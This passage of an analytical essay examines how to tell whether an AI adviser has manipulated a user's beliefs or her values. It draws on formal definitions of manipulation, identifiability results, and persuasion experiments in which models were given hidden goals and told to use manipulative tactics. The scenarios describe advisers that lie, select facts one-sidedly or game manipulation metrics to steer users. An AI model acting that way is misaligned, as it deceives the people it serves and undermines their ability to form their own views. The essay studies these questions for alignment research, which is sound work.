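A sufficiently capable AI might be able to make that prediction. But if an adviser can run the informed-loss test in advance and knows that Mara would take A after reading everything, it can steer her to A by any means and never show her a testimony. *The limits of corrigibility* raises a similar worry about an AI meant to keep people in control over the long run. It argues that such an AI would have to do almost all the work of establishing people's values, and asks why it shouldn't then just maximise them. The AI wouldn't even need to know the values in full, only how they depend on some piece of evidence, like the contents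 of a locked safe. The informed-loss test therefore seems safer as a check that a developer runs on an adviser than as the adviser's own goal.

Becoming informed may also change a person in ways unrelated to what she learns. Reading 2,000 testimonies could leave Mara so sick of the subject that she would take either job. She would learn more from working five years in each job than from any testimony, but that could be a transformative experience, and her choice might then reflect how those years changed her rather than what she learned from them.

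One answer is to ask the informed Mara what she would want the uninformed Mara to do. An exhausted reader can still give sensible advice to someone who isn't exhausted. But she has to know which values to base her advice on. If she uses the weight of 0.4 that Mara has after the selected testimonies, she will recommend B, and the adviser passes. If she uses the 0.7 that both women started with, she will recommend A to both, and the second user's adviser fails. The test worked because it didn't require a choice between old and new values, and this version requires that choice again.

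The criterion must also specify what belongs in E. If E includes every true thing ever written about work and money, some selection from it, perhaps a few memoirs by people who grew up poor, would probably move the second user back above 5/9, so no adviser could be sure of passing. Restricting E to what the adviser had avoids this but lets advisers pass by limiting what they learn. For example, an adviser could interview only former employees who seemed bitter, show Mara every interview, and pass. E could be extended to what the adviser might easily have found out, but someone would then have to judge what was easy.

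"Correct beliefs" needs a limit too. If Mara's informed self knows everything that is true, the test, like the regret test, flags the honest check of A's finances as manipulation whenever the check gives a false alarm. If her informed self knows only what the adviser knew, the check passes, even if the adviser tuned it to produce as many alarms as the adviser could get away with.

Whoever supplies the evidence can also bias the result without lying. *Even the subproblem of ensuring that the AI's answers are informative* describes a hypothetical AI whose understanding of moral philosophy gives too much weight to some kinds of argument. The AI tries to make its arguments easy to understand, which happens to make them very convincing. A user asks it many questions, gets an honest answer to each, notices nothing wrong and comes away with a mistaken value. If a developer relied on that AI to inform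 Mara fully, her informed choice would reflect the AI's bias.

Defenders of the test can accept that someone has to decide these things, just as someone has to when designing any model that separates beliefs from preferences. A developer can at least decide what E contains before learning which job it favours.

### Asking the person beforehand

The developer could ask the real Mara what kinds of influence she would allow, instead of predicting what a hypothetical Mara would choose. A wish about how one's own preferences may change is a meta-preference. Suppose Mara and the second user both say they want to hear both sides and not be lied to. Both of the methods Mara's adviser uses would then violate her wish, while the balanced testimonies would respect the second user's.

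The verdicts depend on what the person happens to want. Six sad stories might be exactly what Mara wanted if she had asked for help caring less about money. If the second user had asked never to care less about pay, the balanced testimonies would violate her wish.

These questions come up in research on corrigibility, the property of an AI that helps the people it serves to correct it. A corrigible AI must not manipulate those people, so one researcher tried to define manipulation formally. His definition starts from a person's power, meaning how far outcomes depend on her acting on her own values:

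power = (average value of the outcome when she acts on her own values) − (average value, by those same values, when she acts on someone else's).

Both averages run over many values that she might have had, so that an AI can't raise her power by giving her convenient ones.

Suppose every weight on pay from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With correct beliefs, Mara takes A if her weight is above 5/9 and B if it is below, and her power is about 1.11. After the lie, B looks better to her at every weight below 1, so she takes B whatever she values, and her power is 0.

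The definition of manipulation combines any loss of power with any change in values:

manipulation = (1 + loss of power) / similarity − 1.

Similarity compares the values she is likely to have with those she would have had if the AI had done nothing, and equals 1 if they are the same. The lie scores 1.11 because she loses power. The selected testimonies don't reduce her power, but they do reduce the similarity, so they also score above zero. This is one of the few formulas that detect both of Mara's cases by design, each through a different term. Unfortunately, the balanced testimonies also reduce the similarity. The researcher recognized this problem, remarking that his measure would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

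The power term can make the formula count an honest warning as manipulation. If A's pay really had fallen to 4, hearing about it would lead Mara to take B whatever she valued, and her power would drop from about 0.62 to 0. The researcher has since abandoned the formalism for another reason. An AI could raise the power score by making the subtracted outcomes terrible, which in practice would mean ruining the outcomes people actually get.

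A participant in the same debate suggested that each request to an AI could permit an ordinary amount of influence. Someone who asks an AI to teach her philosophy expects to change her mind about some things, but doesn't expect it to choose its explanations to steer her toward particular views. The researcher thought this promising, but worried that an AI might misuse the influence it was allowed, for instance by selling it to a propagandist.

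People's wishes about influence often conflict. The researcher gave the example of a man who, on Monday, wishes he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but who doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain. An AI that acts on its best guess about his wishes might change him anyway, while one that waits for instructions would leave him alone, and he might never exercise.

A person's instructions about how she may be influenced also go out of date. *Even the subproblem of ensuring that the AI's answers are informative* raises the question of whether an AI should defer to the user as she was at the start or as she is now. Suppose Mara tells her adviser at 25 never to let her care less about pay. At 40 she asks to hear from colleagues who left for easier jobs, and an adviser bound by the first instruction refuses, even though she would now like to reconsider that preference. But if only her current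 wishes count, an adviser that wants to sell her job B can first talk her out of the rule and then show her the sad stories.

A compromise is to follow her current wishes unless the adviser caused them. This works for the 40-year-old whose wishes changed because of her own experience. It is less helpful for someone who has talked to the same assistant every day for 15 years, because nobody could tell which of her wishes the assistant had not influenced.

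### Judging how the change came about

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, argues that values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. In a fuller account of this view, legitimacy is procedural, as it is for political institutions. It depends on how someone's values changed, not on whether the new values are good.

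The account compares people who come to love jazz. One man finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he keeps listening until he enjoys it. A woman comes to love jazz in a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same taste, so any objection to her case must concern how she acquired it. The proposed difference is that the man directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A third person picks up the taste from a recommender system that keeps playing videos about jazz, and the account leaves that case undecided.

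By this standard, the balanced-truth case is legitimate because the second user can skip testimonies, reread them or stop. Mara can stop reading, but she can't turn to the glad testimonies because the adviser has withheld them. If the adviser would have shown them to her on request, her case looks more like that of the person with the jazz videos. The lie changes nobody's values, so the account doesn't apply to it, and a developer would need a separate rule for false beliefs.

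An objector pointed out that some good changes can't be interrupted safely, just as stopping halfway across a hanging bridge can be dangerous. The defender accepts that the view would rule out some changes people might welcome, and she would even say no to a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. She thinks giving up the requirement would risk much worse. She also doubts that the approval of a single idealised self could settle such cases, because there might be several such selves, as Mara's two reading orders suggest.

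The requirement not to prevent legitimate change covers a case that comparisons with inaction miss. Suppose an adviser earns its commission on job A and hides all 20 testimonies from the second user. Her weight stays at 0.7 and she takes A, as she would have without an adviser. With all the evidence, her weight would have fallen to 0.5 and she would have taken B. Her informed loss is therefore 0.5, and the informed-choice test flags the adviser.

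Kanwal and Tran turn requirements of this kind into constraints on what an AI may do while it serves a person. Three of them bear on these cases:

- Reflective endorsement: judged by the values she has at the end, the person would not much prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.
- Bounded influence: at each step, her expected values stay within a set distance of those she would have under a baseline policy. The sum of these distances over time also has a limit.
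- Epistemic integrity: the AI does not, on average, increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape her preferences.

Reflective endorsement does not help with Mara's case. She prefers B after the selected testimonies, and after the lie she continues to prefer it until she learns what A really pays. Epistemic integrity classifies the lie as manipulation, but neither set of testimonies.

The results for bounded influence depend on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran allow baselines other than inaction, and suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system. By analogy, the baseline for Mara's adviser could be an adviser that shows its users everything.

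| Case | Distance from inaction | Distance from an adviser that shows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Selected truth | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| False statement | 0 | 0.1 |
| Balanced truth | 0.2 | 0 |

With the second baseline and a limit of, say, 0.05 per step, all three verdicts are right. The lie fails because it kept Mara from reading testimonies that would have changed her, and it fails epistemic integrity as well.

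This version is also less sensitive to order than the informed-choice test. If the baseline adviser shows the glad testimonies first, Mara's baseline weight is 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the distance for the selected testimonies shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. It doesn't drop to zero just because she would now choose a different job. But the developer has to pick a limit, and an adviser can exceed it by changing someone's values a lot without affecting any of their choices.

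The formula could mislead in two ways. Because it adds up the distances over time, a small lasting change eventually counts for more than a large brief one. If influence is measured against inaction, the second user's shift of 0.2 would use up a total allowance of 1 in five steps, however fairly she arrived at it. The formula also compares expected values, so an adviser that tossed a coin to decide whether to push Mara's weight up or down by 0.2 would count as having no influence.

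## Measuring whether beliefs or values changed

A developer who wants to stop an adviser from moving Mara's weight on pay by more than 0.05 has to measure that weight. But the developer sees only what Mara does and says, and has to infer from this whether the adviser changed her beliefs, her values, both or neither.

### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle what someone wants. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which is whatever turns R into behaviour. The planner contains her reasoning, biases and mistakes, so Mara's false belief about job A would belong to it. If π is what she would do in every situation, the pair (p, R) fits her behaviour when

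p(R) = π.

Every reward function meets this condition with some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π. More observations wouldn't help, because the result assumes that the observer knows π perfectly.

A common remedy in machine learning is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes an explanation out. By that measure, three absurd explanations of Mara are about as simple as any can be:

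- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the worst action by her own standards.

Each of these explanations needs only a few instructions on top of a program for π, and any explanation that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to produce π. A sensible explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how big the mistakes are. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a sensible explanation would have to include that difference.

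We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which the person has the opposite values and a planner that works against those values, because reversing both takes almost no extra code.

The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, rather than prove, that sensible explanations are complicated. They support this with examples and with past failures to find a simple one.

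They suggest that manipulation could mean pushing a person into situations where she acts badly by her own reward function. Whether Mara's adviser manipulated her would then depend on which explanation we accept. If she wants whatever she does, she never acts badly and nobody can manipulate her. If she wants to avoid whatever she does, she was already doing as badly as possible before she met the adviser.

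People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that observation can't supply these assumptions. A developer might assume that Mara cares about pay and free time and usually picks the job she thinks offers the better mix. With that assumption, the developer can rule out the absurd explanations but still can't tell whether her beliefs or her values changed.

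### Trading beliefs against values

Economists found a version of this problem that arises even for rational people. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, illustrates it with a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. The bets she accepts on his recovery therefore depend both on how likely she thinks it is and on how much she would value the money if it happened. Her utility is "state-dependent", and an observer who sees only her bets can't separate the two. Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he would live with it until something better came along.

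The same thing can happen with Mara. Suppose again that she sees a 20% chance of job A's pay falling to 4, and still prefers A. After talking to an adviser, she prefers B. The adviser may have convinced her that the chance of a cut is 50%. Or she may still think it is 20%, but stories about people trapped in badly paid jobs have made her care four times as much about how she would fare if the cut happened.

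| Explanation | Chance of a cut | Weight on outcomes if there is a cut | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.2 | 1 | 5.64 | 4.9 |
| Her beliefs changed | 0.5 | 1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Her values changed | 0.2 | 4 | 7.68 | 7.84 |

The scores in the last row are 1.6 times those in the row above, and the same would be true of any other job or bet whose result depended on the cut. Such choices would fit both explanations equally well, however many the developer watched her make. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the general result for two possible states. An observer can attribute any probability between 0 and 1 to a person and still account for all her choices by rescaling her utilities.

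Someone who only wants to predict Mara's choices can ignore the problem, but a test for deception requires knowing her actual beliefs. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) points out that, for insurance, assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state gives correct predictions but may give the wrong beliefs. The assumption is reasonable only if the person has no stake in what happens, and Mara has a stake in her salary.

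Tsakas proposes asking about something else that the person has no stake in. One could tell Mara that an analyst has predicted a pay cut, but that there is an even chance the analyst was guessing at random. She then bets on whether the analyst was guessing, first supposing that the cut happens and then supposing that it doesn't. Once her salary is settled, she has no reason to care how good the analyst was, so these bets reveal only probabilities.

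Suppose her bets imply that the chance the analyst was guessing is 1/4 if the cut happens and 2/3 if it doesn't. These must average out to the even chance she was told about, which requires that she now gives the cut a probability of 0.4:

0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1/2.

By Bayes's rule, the probability of a cut if the analyst was guessing is then (0.4 × 1/4) ÷ 1/2 = 0.2. A random guess gives her no information about a cut, so 0.2 is also what she believed before she heard about the analyst. The developer can therefore rule out that the adviser had raised her estimate to 50%.

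The method still relies on the untestable assumption that Mara has no other reason to care about the analyst. It also requires her to update her beliefs by Bayes's rule, although Tsakas thinks extra data could correct for people who don't.

### Asking, fixing the facts and correcting

In Mara's two original cases, a developer could start by asking her what job A pays. After the lie she would say 4, and after the selected testimonies she would say 8. Believing her is another normative assumption, since speaking is also behaviour, but it seems safe when she has no reason to hide the answer. Believing what she says about her values is less safe, because she may not know how much weight she gives to pay, and the order of the questions could affect her answer.

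The developer could instead have Mara choose with the facts fixed. She is offered two unnamed jobs, one guaranteed to have pay 8 and free time 2, the other pay 4 and free time 7. These are the real terms of A and B. After the lie, she picks the first job, because her weight on pay is still 0.7. After the selected testimonies, she picks the second. Repeating the choice with other terms would narrow down her weight on pay. But the test works only if she believes the stated terms, and someone who has been persuaded that high salaries never last might not.

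Re-testing Mara after a correction also helps distinguish the two cases. If a trustworthy source confirms both salaries, she returns to A in the false-statement case and stays with B in the selected-truth case. The correction must cover only the facts about the jobs, because showing her the 14 missing testimonies would raise her weight on pay to 0.6 and bring her back to A in the selected-truth case too. If she doesn't return to A after the lie is corrected, she might not believe the correction.

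### How much people change without any influence

Mara might also have changed her mind without an adviser. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how stable people's moral choices are when no AI is trying to influence them. Participants were given eight facts about each of two imaginary patients, such as their number of dependent children, time spent waiting and any history of violent crime, and decided which patient should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which together spanned up to two weeks.

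People gave different answers to the same comparison about 6% to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided. The facts about the patients never changed, so new beliefs about the patients can't explain the different answers.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact in each session, like Mara's weight on pay. They sorted people by whether their answers and their estimated decision rules were stable. Among the 153 people for whom both were unstable, the weights shifted considerably from session to session. The 147 people for whom both were stable came to rely more on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a quicker rule. Keswani and colleagues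 think an AI should take account of the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they conclude that it's impossible to tell the two apart from a record of choices.

A developer would therefore learn little from seeing Mara switch from A to B after one conversation, especially as she rates the two jobs almost equally. A randomised experiment can account for drift by comparing people who talked to the adviser with similar people who didn't. This gives the adviser's average effect but doesn't show which individuals would have changed anyway.

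### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions in real use

Studies of real conversations have no such comparison group, but they can cover many more people. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest. The second model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

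Most of their results concern the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what she did afterwards. They also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720), distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270), and no distorted value judgments.

That last result is weaker evidence than it appears. For beliefs, one sign was that the user had acted on a false understanding. For value judgments and actions, the signs included regret or resentment, as when someone sent a message the assistant wrote and later felt that it wasn't really her. Mara would show no regret after the selected testimonies, because job B is better by her new values. The more completely an assistant changes what someone cares about, the less likely she is to complain, so such changes could be common and still go undetected by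 this method.

Sharma and colleagues warn that finding no cases doesn't mean there were none, and they think their figures are probably lower bounds. A person can follow an assistant's advice, regret it and never return to say so. Because of privacy restrictions, they also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't have seen a change that built up over months.

Their category for value judgments covers people who hand their moral judgments over to the assistant, for example by asking whether they are a good person. This too is different from a change in θ, since people can ask for such judgments while their own values stay the same, and their values can change even if they never ask.

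### Experiments with hidden aims

In an experiment, researchers can assign the adviser's aim and ask people for their views before and after the advice. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine such studies by Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100, learned more about it and rated it again. About a third talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the same model, which again had a hidden goal but had instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest read a set of cards.

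In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's responses contained a manipulative tactic such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. Yet the two versions had similar effects on people's opinions about policy, and both had larger effects than the cards. The model was most effective in finance. In health, people who talked to the version told not to deceive were less likely than people who read the cards to become more convinced of their original view.

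These ratings measure different things, although the researchers call them all beliefs. In the investment question, people judged which division of money between a safe fund and a risky one would earn the most over five years, which is a belief. In the supplement question, they said which of two products they preferred. This is a derived preference, because it depends on what they believe about side effects and how much they mind them. The policy question measured an attitude. The researchers also measured actions, such as whether people would sign a petition or give up part of their bonus, but they did not measure values.

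Of the three versions, the one told not to deceive is closest to the adviser in the selected-truth case, since it argued for one side and was supposed to stay honest. But the cards were one-sided too, so the comparison measures only what a conversation adds to a one-sided selection, not the effect of the selection itself.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests for advice. Their 1,035 participants, from Britain and the United States, discussed a question with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it or getting her to spend money. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

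The ratings moved by an average of about 16 points, but in both directions, and the median change was near zero. Everyone talked to some version of the assistant, so the study doesn't show how far ratings would have moved if people had simply given them twice without a conversation in between. The comparison between versions is more informative. People whose assistant had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief it favoured.

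In one question that closely resembles Mara's, someone is deciding whether to spend more time on her career for the money or to improve her quality of life. The statement to rate was that overworking can improve life outcomes. If a person agrees less with this after the conversation, we can't tell from the rating whether she has learned something about the effects of overwork or now cares less about money and so counts different things as an improvement.

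Before the conversation, participants rated how important wealth, close relationships and other goals were in their lives, and answered questions about their moral values. The researchers used the answers to personalise some of the conversations. Asking the same questions again afterwards could have separated changes in values from changes in beliefs, but the researchers didn't do this. The study therefore measured changes in stated beliefs, some of them partly evaluative, but not changes in values.

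Both studies also suggest that reading a conversation is a poor way to judge its effect. In the DeepMind studies, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction. Shen and colleagues tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion in text and found that most of the scores were unrelated to how far people's ratings moved, with the highest correlation at 0.137.

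### Persuasion with many facts

The political experiments are closer to the selected-truth case in one respect, because much of the persuasion seems to come from information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers randomly assigned the instructions that models followed and counted the factual claims in each conversation. They compared the average number of claims under each instruction with people's attitudes afterwards. According to Akbulut and colleagues, factual richness persuaded people more than personalisation or larger models did. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a simple correlation, although instructions that produce more claims might also differ in other ways.

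In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, some of the same researchers (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, so these experiments measured attitudes. The table shows how many more points AI moved people than each group of human persuaders did.

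| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies themselves and had spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. Even after coaching that let them practise against the AI, they remained 4.1 points behind it. Their disadvantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI's replies as short and slow as a human's, which also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

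Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These experiments therefore mix the two ways of influencing Mara. One conversation may contain 37 claims, some true and some false, all chosen to support one side. If a person agrees more with the policy at the end, we can't tell from her rating whether the true or false claims were responsible.

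We also can't tell whether her values changed. A person's attitude towards a policy usually depends on what she believes its effects are and how much she cares about them. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade better, and say they can't tell from their data which is right. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first and third could work entirely through beliefs. The second could also work through salience, if the argument that suits someone is about a consideration she had overlooked.

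The fourth experiment measured an action, how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Those who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average. Again, they might have learned how much good a small donation does, or come to care more about the children.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

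This is some evidence against a large and lasting change in values, at least from a single conversation of about 15 minutes. But it isn't evidence that only beliefs changed, because people forget facts, and a consideration can also matter less to them once nobody is drawing attention to it. If the selected testimonies worked by drawing Mara's attention to friendship, her weight on pay might drift back towards 0.7 within months, after she had already taken job B.

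### Testing the effect of selection alone

None of these studies gives people only true facts, varies only which facts they see, and then measures their values. Such an experiment seems feasible because most of its parts already exist.

An experimenter could collect 20 real testimonies about working long hours, 6 regretful and 14 glad, and randomly assign participants to read the regretful ones, all 20 or none. Everyone would learn how many were glad and how many regretful, so that the selection couldn't mislead anyone about how common regret was. Another group would read none of the testimonies but be told a false salary for one job, which the experimenter would correct at the end.

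Participants would then say what each job pays and choose between pairs of unnamed jobs with guaranteed terms, much as Keswani and colleagues' participants chose between patients. The false salary should change what people say the job pays but not how they choose when the terms are guaranteed. If the regretful testimonies lower the weight people give to pay in those choices but don't change their answers about the facts, selection has probably changed their values. Repeating the choices some weeks later would show whether the change lasted.

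The result could still be disputed. Even if everyone knows that 14 of the 20 workers were glad, a participant who has read only the regretful testimonies knows more about what regret is like and less about what the glad workers enjoyed. A follower of Stigler and Becker could say that she has learned how rewarding free time is and that her tastes have not changed.
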